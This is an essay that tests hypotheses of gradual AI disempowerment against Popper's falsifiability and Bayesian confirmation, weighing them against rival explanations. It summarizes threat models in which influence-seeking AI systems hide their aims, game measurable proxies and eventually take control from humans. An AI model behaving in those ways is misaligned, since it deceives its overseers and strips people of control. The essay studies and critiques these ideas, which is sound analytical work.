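# Falsifiability and Bayesian confirmation as standards for judging slow AI failure hypotheses

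## What slow AI failure hypotheses claim and what they predict early on

Slow AI failure is a possible scenario in which people gradually lose control over their economies, governments and cultures as artificial intelligence takes over more of the work of running them. In the better-known scenario, one very capable system escapes its makers and abruptly seizes power. AI safety researchers have described the slow version since at least 2019, more recently under the name "gradual disempowerment". CBS News (2026) covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

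The idea is hard to judge because its first effects would resemble troubles that most societies already have. Suppose a reader learns that trust in public institutions has fallen, that AI companies have gained sway over the agencies that regulate them (regulatory capture), and that employers are hiring fewer people into junior office jobs. These could be early stages of slow failure. They could also have little to do with AI, or AI could be making them worse in ways that laws, unions and elections will put right. So there are three hypotheses to compare:

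- **The slow-failure hypothesis (S):** AI will gradually and irreversibly remove human control over society, by pursuing measurable proxies, seeking influence or replacing human participation.
- **The ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O):** the early problems have familiar social causes, to which AI adds little.
- **The correctable-harm hypothesis (M):** AI does worsen these problems, but institutions will correct them.

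O is an alternative to S only as an explanation of the early problems. Even if O is correct about 2026, slow failure could begin later, with more capable systems. Under both M and S, AI is already doing some of the damage, but the two hypotheses differ on whether people can stop it.

### Three accounts of slow failure

The oldest of the main accounts is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such score. Machine learning improves by trial and error against a score, so it increases people's ability to pursue measurable goals much faster than their ability to pursue what they actually want. Society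 then relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for the things it cares about, such as profit for value to customers or complaint numbers for public safety. When the pressure to score well becomes strong enough, improving the proxy no longer serves the goal. For example, a police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them.

In Christiano's scenario, people notice such failures for a while and repair the proxies. He expected the repairs to stop working once the system grew too complex for human reasoning, because other AI systems with measurable targets of their own would then make the repairs. In the meantime, people get richer, populist movements push for reform without a clear aim, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Eventually, people still hold offices and own shares but have lost any real ability to influence where society is going.

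Christiano added a different mechanism, influence-seeking. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because people trust systems that perform well with more. The training process cannot easily distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise, but found it very plausible that they would arise by default. Early on, they provide useful services and sensible policy advice, with an occasional bad failure, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. After this slow build-up, the end comes suddenly during a war, a disaster or a cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover. It could also come quietly, with military leaders finding that their orders have no effect.

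Both stories describe what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, the task of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. A reader can therefore accept Christiano's description of failure and still think S improbable.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, did without coordinated power-seeking by machines. Ordinary competition is enough for their argument, which consists of six claims:

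1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
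4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one aggravates misalignment in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and together, humans become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argued that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Nobody has to intend this, because companies and agencies that keep people in their decisions lose ground to those that do not. The early signs are therefore a steady transfer of work and judgement to AI and growing political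 influence for the firms that supply it. The end state ranges from people living comfortably without any say to people being unable to secure their own subsistence.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event ends humanity's prospects, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This risk comes from interactions among harms that AI ethics researchers already study, including misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability. Trouble in one sector spreads to others, and the effects feed back on their causes.

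Her illustration is set in 2035. Its early signs are convincing deepfakes, seemingly isolated break-ins to household devices, citizens who censor themselves because they know they are under surveillance, and sudden market falls caused by trading algorithms. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

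Kasirzadeh's account fits S less closely than those of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues because it ends in collapse, whereas theirs allow for a society that keeps functioning with no human effectively in charge. A collapse would also end human control, but the evidence to look for would be fragility rather than lost human influence. She considered the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms, and replied that the complexity makes the model more realistic and that simulations could refine it. This answers the charge of oversimplification better than the charge of unpredictability. She left open which early-warning signals would show that a society was nearing the threshold.

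### Why the early signs look ordinary

Christiano wrote that, in the short term, the forces taking control away from humans would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, or like principal-agent problems, where it is hard to get an employee or official to serve the people who appointed them. He expected legitimate argument about whether the purposes of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Good economic news would not settle the matter, because looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the systems would be pursuing.

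Kulveit and colleagues also expect prosperity to hide the loss, because people can become richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In one illustrative scenario, wages rise before they collapse, and governments that adopt AI may at first provide better public services. To show how economic power turns into political power, they point to the lobbying that companies already do.

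*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise warns that human control may decline too subtly to detect before commanders have ceded their authority, although it also suggests that long-run statistical tracking might reveal the trend in time.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, offers a more specific candidate for an early sign. It examines situational disempowerment, in which relying on an assistant leaves a person with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not authentically their own. Deferring to a chatbot does not count by itself. The paper predicts that people working alone will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output expresses different values from the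 output of humans alone, then important work is already moving away from human values. An investigator could at least try to measure this shift.

Both Christiano and Kulveit et al. said from the start that the early signs of slow AI failure would look ordinary, rather than adding this later to rescue a failed forecast. But predicting ordinary signs does not make them evidence. If lobbying looks the same with or without slow failure, we learn very little from seeing it.

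Critics who call AI catastrophe unfalsifiable have mostly had sudden takeover in mind. A defender of that view can explain the lack of visible trouble today by saying that no system is capable enough yet, or that a capable one is hiding its aims. The difficulty with slow failure is somewhat different, because most of the literature describes signs that are easy to see but whose meaning is uncertain. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are an exception, since they too look harmless until they would gain by acting otherwise. The same complaints about hidden danger therefore apply to that part of his account.

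### The case for the rival hypotheses

Historical precedent supports O. Regulators served the industries they regulated, trust in government fell and graduates struggled to find work long before anyone deployed a language model, and social scientists have explanations for all of it that don't involve AI. People may also blame AI too readily. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observed that whether AI caused corporate layoffs matters less politically than whether the public thinks it did.

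For O to be true, AI must so far have changed little in the way institutions work. The main published reasons for thinking so come from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the effects on society take decades. The pair's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), distinguishes having access to a capability from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The guide also notes that AI manipulation of elections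 had not happened, though many people had thought it imminent. Both observations date from 2025, so they don't show how far AI has spread since.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects in the long run, so they do not defend O over that period. Their central argument, which supports M, is that benefits and harms arise when someone deploys a system, and that people can intervene at many points in the long causal chain between a new capability and its effect on society. In medicine, for example, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all restrict what a doctor can hand over to a chatbot. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For diffuse harms, they recommend resilience, meaning policies that help institutions adapt to unforeseen effects. In their original essay, they compared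 their concerns with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and judged such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

The strongest recent support for M comes from social theory. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out feedback that would restrain the danger, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also thinks that institutions in the United States, the European Union and China differ too much for a uniform global decline to be likely.

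The objection is good but goes too far in places. Kasirzadeh did mention negative feedback, in a note about the threshold beyond which it can no longer contain an escalating process. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether humans would notice and coordinate, and answered that economic pressure would spill over into the politics and culture that people would need to defend themselves. Christiano expected popular reform movements and governments that slow AI down, but thought the movements would lack direction and the governments would fall behind their competitors. Everyone here expects people to resist, and the open question is whether resistance works. Jedlička's history is ambiguous on that point. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects serious social conflict, which may not correct the problem.

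Another weakness of M is that it says institutions will correct the harm, while its defenders often show only that they could. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI may concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions unless societies reinforce the local foundations of those institutions. The outcome therefore depends on whether societies do so. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they acknowledged that sclerosis in the US federal government is an obstacle to the resilience they recommend.

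Their view is also hard to refute, which matters when critics make the same complaint about S. In their 2025 guide, they accepted that the thesis looks almost tautological to many readers. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, and they declined to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. But they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve their own capabilities.

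*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the best-known reply to them, is by AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving "AI 2027" scenario. It disputes six of their theses, but only some of those disputes bear on slow failure. How quickly society will adopt advanced AI is relevant, because rapid adoption would remove O's main support and leave institutions less time for the corrections that M requires. The dispute over whether superintelligence is a coherent idea is mostly irrelevant, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only machines that outcompete people at most of the jobs society depends on.

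### Five early observations

The table lists what we should expect to see under each hypothesis. The S column draws mainly on Christiano and on Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor made no such list, so the entries for O and M are inferences from the definitions and the arguments above.

| Early observation | If S is true | If O is true | If M is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in public institutions falls | Likely. Institutions improve their measured results while serving people less well. | Likely. Scandal, polarisation and slow growth explain it, as in earlier decades. | Likely at first. Trust recovers after specific failures are repaired. |
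| AI companies gain sway over regulators | Likely. Wealth from AI buys policies that produce more of it. | Likely. Any industry of that size and wealth would do the same. | Likely at first. Courts, voters or rival firms later loosen the hold. |
| Employers hire fewer junior staff | Likely. Displacement starts there and moves up to senior roles. | Likely in a weak economy, with little difference between jobs that AI can do and jobs it cannot. | Likely where AI can do the work. New tasks, retraining or bargaining then reopen the way in. |
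| Incomes rise and public services improve | Likely for a time. Comfort hides the loss of influence. | Possible, as part of ordinary growth. | Likely, and people keep their say over how to use the gains. |
| Institutions catch and fix small AI failures | Likely for a time. The fixes stop working as the systems grow more complex. | Likely. The failures resemble other software faults. | Likely, and the fixes keep working as the systems improve. |

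None of the five is surprising under any of the three hypotheses. The hypotheses differ on the causes and on what happens afterwards. Junior hiring offers the best early chance of telling O from the other two, since labour-market data can show whether hiring fell more in the jobs that AI can do. The last row is the hardest to use for telling S from M. Christiano warned that if people do well at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning of the large one, so a good record of repairs is compatible with his account too.

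### Predictions and the assumptions behind them

A household example shows how a hypothesis, a prediction and an auxiliary hypothesis differ. A homeowner finds a damp patch on the kitchen wall and suspects a leaking pipe. The hypothesis is that a pipe is leaking, and the prediction is that the water meter will keep turning with every tap shut. The prediction follows only if the meter works, the pipe is on the house side of the meter, and the leak is fast enough to move the dial. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the meter stands still, the homeowner can give up either the leak hypothesis or one of the assumptions. Blaming the meter is reasonable if a plumber can then test it, but it is an evasion if the homeowner would have found something to blame whatever the dial did.

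S alone implies nothing about junior hiring in 2026. A prediction also requires assuming that current systems can do junior work, that employers have adopted them for it, and that the employment statistics are reliable. Christiano's account casts doubt on assumptions like the last one. If AI systems come to optimise for the appearance of safety and prosperity, reported crime and wealth may stop tracking actual crime and wealth. The rival hypotheses also need auxiliary assumptions. O requires that AI has spread too little to matter, and M requires that legislatures and courts act while they still have the power to.

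Philosophers of science disagree about when it is fair to defend a hypothesis by changing the assumptions around it, and three of their standards apply here. Karl Popper required that a scientific hypothesis be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes over time. He asked whether their defenders' revisions predict new facts, some of which are later confirmed, or only accommodate facts already known. On the Bayesian view, belief comes in degrees, and an observation supports a hypothesis over a rival to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival.

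## Popper's falsifiability criterion applied to slow failure

Karl Popper's criterion grew out of a doubt he had as a student in Vienna in 1919. He was a Marxist for a time and volunteered at one of the psychologist Alfred Adler's clinics for children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he saw a critical spirit in Einstein that he could not find in Marx, Freud or Adler.

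In his lecture *Science*, later the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled telling Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was confident because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper thought the new case showed only that Adler could interpret it using his theory, as he could any case. Adler's theory can explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child, by saying that each needed to prove to himself that he dared to do it. Freud's theory can also explain both, by repression in the first man and sublimation in the second.

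Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it could have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly farther from it than usual. Astronomers can check this by comparing a photograph of the stars taken during an eclipse with one taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. If there had been no shift, as everyone before Einstein would have expected, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction like this one.

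### How refutation works

No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan contradicts it. Popper (1959) based his falsifiability criterion on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). He held that natural laws are universal statements and that each one prohibits something. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines. The asymmetry is reversed for statements that something exists. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but failing to find one does not prove that there are none, because nobody can search all of space and time.

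Popper defined falsifiability in terms of basic statements, which report observable events at particular places and times, such as "there is a black swan on this lake today". A theory is falsifiable if some possible basic statements, whether true or not, contradict it. He called these the theory's potential falsifiers. Popper also wanted a theory to be rejected as false only if other people could reproduce or check the effect that contradicted it, since a stray observation may be a mistake. They can check a one-time event by examining witnesses and documents.

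Popper did not think observation makes basic statements certain. In his view, investigators decide to accept them, as a jury decides on a verdict that a court may later overturn, and stop testing when they reach statements they can easily agree on. If they cannot agree, he suggested, they may not be dealing with observable events.

This is a serious difficulty for the slow-failure hypothesis (S). People who disagree about S may not agree on whether citizens still control their government, whereas astronomers who disagree about Einstein can still agree on where the stars are in a photograph. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warned that there may be no discrete point at which a consensus recognises that things have gone wrong. A sudden takeover, the scenario most critics had in mind, would be far easier to recognise, so this problem is worse for slow failure.

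Falsifiability also comes in degrees. Popper counted one theory as more falsifiable than another if it has all the other's potential falsifiers and some of its own. By this standard, the claim that humans will have permanently lost control by a given year is more falsifiable the earlier that year is. If one hypothesis gives the year as 2040 and another as 2060, evidence that humans have control in 2060 or later would contradict both, but evidence that they have control in 2050 would contradict only the first.

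Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it survives serious attempts to refute it, and he held that the severity of the tests matters more than their number. He considered Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, even though people had seen black crows far more often than they had measured the charge. Corroboration also differs from probability. A bold, precise theory is less likely to be true before anyone tests it, so it gains more corroboration by passing. Palmists get little credit for their successes because such vague predictions were likely to come true anyway. By this standard, falling trust and corporate lobbying do not corroborate S, since people who had never heard of S would have expected both.

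An unfalsifiable statement may still be meaningful and true. Popper called it "a sheer myth" that he had proposed falsifiability as a test of meaning. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. If the slow failure hypothesis S is unfalsifiable, this means only that its defenders cannot yet claim the kind of support that Eddington's eclipse observations gave Einstein's theory.

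### Eventually, probably and if

Whether S is falsifiable depends on how its defenders state it. The weakest version is "humans will eventually lose control". If people still run their governments in 2100, that would not refute it, because the loss could come in 2150. Popper made the same point about tossing a penny. "Every head is followed immediately by a tail" is easy to refute, but "every head is followed by a tail sooner or later" is not, because the tail could always come later. In the notation above, the claim is only that S(T) is true for some year T, and no finite record can rule out every T.

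The word "irreversibly" also makes S impossible to prove, because however long people had been without control, they might still regain it. Critics of sudden-takeover arguments point out that "a machine will one day seize power" can never be refuted, but that claim could at least be proved if a machine did seize power.

A defender may claim only that loss of control is likely. Popper admitted that probability statements caused his criterion serious trouble. A fair coin will land heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so such a run does not strictly contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Scientists still reject probability hypotheses on this kind of evidence. Popper proposed making this practice an explicit rule, under which scientists treat extremely improbable results as ruled out and reject the hypothesis if the deviation is reproducible.

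The rule works for coins because anyone can toss them again, but human history happens only once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to humans losing control by 2060, and they don't lose it. The forecaster gave that outcome a 30% probability, which is far too high to justify rejecting the forecast.

A forecaster could offer many smaller predictions instead. If someone gives each of twenty predictions a 90% chance and only ten come true, the chance of a result that bad or worse is about 1 in 140,000, provided the predictions are independent. Predictions about slow failure would not be independent, because Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one system to spread to others. Ten misses might have a single cause, and a fair rule would have to allow for that.

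A claim that failure is "likely" is even weaker if it sets no deadline. A constant risk of 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance of failure over one century and a 92% chance over five. With any constant annual risk, the cumulative chance approaches certainty over time. Popper objected to a similar argument in physics, which held that a universe in equilibrium would almost certainly return to an ordered state by chance if we waited long enough. He wrote that such reasoning would let us expect anything we liked.

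The most testable version of the hypothesis is that if human labour becomes unnecessary, states will respond less to their citizens. This is a universal statement, and it would be falsified by a state that no longer needs human labour but responds to its citizens as well as before. No state has reached that point, but Popper required only that a statement be testable, and investigators can already test a weaker version, that states respond less to their citizens when they depend less on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which rely largely on oil or other outside income. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

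Norway looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis, since it earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a healthy democracy. A defender could reply that Norway also taxes wages, and that it was a democracy before it found oil. This reply is fair if the defender also says which states the hypothesis does cover, so that others can check them.

However, the conditional could be true even if S is false. Human labour might always be necessary, or people might find other ways to hold their governments to account.

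### Laws, trends and prophecies

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he accepted that the evolution of life or of a society obeys causal laws, such as those of mechanics and heredity. But he argued that the process happens only once, so a description of it is a historical statement and cannot itself be a law. He argued that trends are not laws either, since a population may grow for centuries and then stop growing within a few decades when conditions change. Anyone who predicts that a trend will continue has to explain what conditions sustain it and why those conditions will last.

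Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. No law guarantees that this trend will continue or, if the share starts to fall, that it will go on falling to zero. To their credit, they describe a mechanism, in which managers replace staff with AI because competitors are doing so, rather than just extrapolating from a trend. This is close to the kind of social explanation that Popper favoured. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls it "situational logic", which means explaining events by what individuals have reason to do in their circumstances. Kulveit and colleagues occasionally slip into prophecy, though, as when they write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to use AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

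Popper also argued, more ambitiously, that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on what people come to know, which scientific methods cannot predict. He considered this a matter of strict logic, according to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. If he was right, the argument counts against S, which depends on AI that nobody has built yet, and against the correctable-harm hypothesis (M), which depends on remedies that nobody has devised yet. But the argument seems too strong. Engineers predicted for decades that computer chips would get faster without knowing how their successors would manage it. Popper also accepted conditional predictions in the social sciences, and the best parts of the case for S are conditional.

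Marxism is the closest precedent for S among Popper's examples, because it too predicts that familiar troubles will build up over many years towards a drastic end. Marxists expected capitalism's crises to grow more severe until socialism replaced it. Popper thought that some early versions of the theory, such as Marx's account of the coming revolution, made testable predictions that turned out to be false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which made the theory irrefutable. Meanwhile, its supporters found confirmation throughout the newspaper, both in what it reported and in what it left out.

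A convinced believer in S can read the news as Popper's Marxists did, since layoffs, lobbying and rising incomes all fit the hypothesis. The comparison is partly unfair, because Marx's followers changed their theory after its predictions had failed, whereas Christiano and Kulveit et al. described these signs in advance. S as defined here has no dated prediction that could have failed, so at present it is more like Adler's theory than like early Marxism. Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

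The remedy is harder to apply to a warning. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, after the myth in which a prophecy sets off the events that lead Oedipus to kill his father. People who warn of slow failure hope the warning will help prevent it. If governments act on the warning and humans stay in control, believers in S can say that the warning worked, and sceptics can say that there was never any danger. To avoid this dispute, a forecaster would have to say in advance which government actions would mean the prediction no longer applies.

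### Testing the six claims

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is more detailed than S, so it is worth testing claim by claim.

| Claim | Falsifiable as written? | What would make it falsifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well, but not automatically. | No. "Fairly" sets no threshold. | A measure, such as how often policy follows majority opinion, with a minimum score. |
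| 2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, and implicitly through their labour and thought. | No. It states only that two mechanisms exist. | An estimate of how much influence people lose when a system depends on them less. |
| 3. If the systems rely less on people, people can influence them less, and the systems might drift from what people want. | The part about influence is, given an agreed measure. The part about drift is not, because "might" allows any outcome. | "Will drift", with a measure and a deadline. |
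| 4. Where the systems reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. | No. "May" allows any outcome. | "Will", with a comparison of AI-run and human-run firms that face the same incentives. |
| 5. Misalignment in one system can aggravate misalignment in others. | No. One example proves it, and no observation refutes it. | A claim about how often or how quickly the trouble spreads. |
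| 6. Growing misalignment would likely leave humans disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. | No. It is a probability with no time limit. | A date, a rule for rejection and an agreed test of whether people can still influence outcomes. |

Only the part of claim 3 about influence is falsifiable roughly as it stands. Most of the other claims could be made falsifiable by adding a measure or a date, or by using a stronger verb. Parts of claim 6 could not, because whether the outcome would be a catastrophe is a value judgement. Claim 6 is also partly true by definition, since a society whose institutions are no longer accountable to people is already close to one in which people are disempowered.

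Much of the trouble comes from the words "might", "may" and "can", which careful scholars use to avoid overstating their case. By Popper's criterion, each one removes potential falsifiers. This isn't always a fault. Claim 5 is unfalsifiable because it asserts so little that history has already proved it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence public policy and popular attitudes. But the conclusion that humans would *likely* lose their influence does not follow from a series of things that merely *can* happen. It depends on the stronger versions in the right-hand column, which still need testing.

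Claim 2 has a different problem because nobody has observed what happens when the most important cause in the argument, implicit influence, is removed entirely. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this influence is hard to recognise because we have never seen its absence, and they are probably right. Until someone observes that absence, the evidence has to come from partial cases like the rentier states.

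"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular content still created by people. Turning any of these measures into a test would require specifying a value and a date that would count against the paper's argument.

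### What a dated prediction loses

Here is one way to rewrite claim 3, with figures chosen only for illustration:

> By the end of 2040, labour's share of GDP will have fallen below 45% in at least ten rich countries. In at least seven of the first ten countries where this happens, policy will follow majority opinion at least a fifth less often over the following five years than it did from 2020 to 2025.

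This prediction could easily fail. If labour's share stays near 60%, AI is not replacing human work as quickly as the forecaster thought. If the share falls but policy still follows public opinion as closely as before, the result is more damaging, because it contradicts the link between labour and influence that the argument depends on.

But the rewritten claim leaves out part of what worried Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote about culture as well as the state, and about a loss that people could not reverse. The prediction could come true and every country could still recover by 2060. It could also come true for reasons unrelated to AI, if trade or weak unions reduced labour's share and polarisation made governments stop listening. In that case, a successful prediction would do little to distinguish S from the ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O).

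A failed prediction would also be inconclusive. If the changes arrived in 2045, the prediction would be false, but S might still be true. A defender of S could reasonably make that argument once, but moving the date every few years would shield S from refutation, as Popper accused the Marxists of doing with their theory.

Another worry is that an index of how often policy follows public opinion is a proxy, and Christiano expected proxies to fail. One of his examples is legislation that seems to help constituents while undermining their ability to see real problems. A government could also raise its score by changing what the public wants, so the score might be high because S was true. An investigator could guard against this by using several measures that are hard to manipulate together, but someone who takes Christiano's account seriously will never fully trust a good score. The test is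 therefore fairer to Kulveit and colleagues' version of S than to Christiano's.

### The rivals under the same test

Popper thought a good hypothesis should prohibit something, and part of O does this by ruling out a large contribution from AI. Once someone defines "large", a study of hiring or lobbying could refute that part. O also concerns problems that already exist, so nobody has to wait until 2040 to test it. This makes it the most falsifiable of the three hypotheses. The part about familiar causes is harder to refute because there are so many of them. If interest rates fail to explain a fall in junior hiring, a defender of O can try trade, then demography, then a change in management fashion. "Some ordinary cause explains it" is an existence claim, so failing to find the cause does not refute it.

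M is no more falsifiable than S. It implies that institutions will eventually correct each harm that AI causes. No finite record can refute this, just as no finite record of coin tosses can refute the claim that every head is eventually followed by a tail. If AI companies still dominate their regulators after thirty years, the correction may still come later. M becomes falsifiable if its defenders set a time limit, for example that whenever a court or official inquiry finds that AI companies have captured a regulator, the country will restore the regulator's independence within ten years. A single capture that lasted eleven years after such a finding would refute this version. It would not establish S, because the correction might just be late.

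A critic who rejects S as unfalsifiable and then accepts M by default applies Popper's criterion inconsistently. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, described a similar mistake in a 2017 blog post and called people who make it "vulgopopperians". They know the white swan example, and whenever two hypotheses compete, they treat the one they prefer as the claim that "all swans are white" and put the whole burden of proof on the other.

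Haggstrom's case concerned superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed humans in general intelligence. Two of his colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, doubted that anyone would build it within a century or so. By Haggstrom's account, they treated their view as correct until someone built it, and dismissed all other evidence as showing "mere logical possibility". He pointed out that an opponent could just as well assume that superintelligence is achievable until someone proves that an obstacle makes it impossible. He defended neither approach and thought that the two hypotheses should start on equal terms.

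That dispute was about whether a technology is possible, not about gradual loss of control, but his point also applies to slow failure. A critic can demand to see a society that has permanently lost control to AI, and a believer in S can demand proof that institutions always recover. Neither can meet the other's demand, and Popper's asymmetry gives neither side an advantage, because neither S nor M is a universal law that a single observation could refute.

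### Laudan's objection

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that trying to separate science from non-science was a mistake. In "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983), he objected that Popper's criterion counts too many claims as scientific. For example, it includes the claims of people who believe that the Earth is flat, because observation can refute them, even though observation has refuted them. The criterion also leaves the status of well-supported existence claims unclear, such as the claim that atoms exist. Laudan concluded that we should stop asking whether a theory is scientific and ask how good the evidence for it is. On his view, a critic who calls S unscientific has told us nothing about whether to believe it.

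Popper had partial answers to this. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he presented the criterion as a proposed convention, to be judged by its usefulness, and not as a discovery about the essence of science. He also accepted that a falsifiable theory can be false, as the flat-Earth theory is, and people who defend that theory by explaining away every observation are breaking his rules of method. Laudan was right that the criterion does not measure how strong the evidence for a hypothesis is. It can still show what a hypothesis needs before evidence could count against it, which is useful to know for S.

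Popper agreed that an existence claim is unfalsifiable on its own, but said that it can become testable as part of a larger theory. His example was hafnium, element 72, which chemists searched for in vain until Niels Bohr predicted some of its properties from his theory of the atom. The claim that humans will lose control is likewise unfalsifiable on its own. To make it testable, its defenders would need a theory that predicts which institutions will leave human control first, and under what conditions, in enough detail for others to check.

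## Does being unfalsifiable count against a hypothesis?

Popper allowed that an unfalsifiable statement might be true. Many critics of AI catastrophe go further and treat unfalsifiability as a reason for disbelief. None of them sets out the reasoning formally, but it comes to this:

1. Until the catastrophe happens, the hypothesis predicts nothing that its rivals don't predict as well.
2. A hypothesis with no distinctive predictions deserves no more credence than it had before anyone looked at the evidence, and that was low. (Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Credence before the evidence is called the prior.)
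3. So we should set the hypothesis aside.

### The critics and their target

In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm a16z published in 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position of people who fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific". He asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He complained that their usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

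Andreessen treated job loss as a separate risk and didn't call it untestable. He thought history had already refuted it, because earlier panics about machinery, outsourcing and automation had ended with more jobs at higher wages. A claim that history can refute is falsifiable. His own claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" is harder to falsify. He expected that if AI replaced all existing labour, new demand would create new jobs, and that if AI then took those, the cycle would repeat. Because the number of cycles has no limit, even very long unemployment would not contradict his claim.

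Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, came closest to stating both premises. He was commenting on a communications strategy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), whose objectives included shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before doom, so their theories appeared unfalsifiable. He thought anyone who could predict extinction with high confidence should be able to predict something else first. By his reading, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, whereas he put it below 20%. He based his low prior on the record of earlier technologies.

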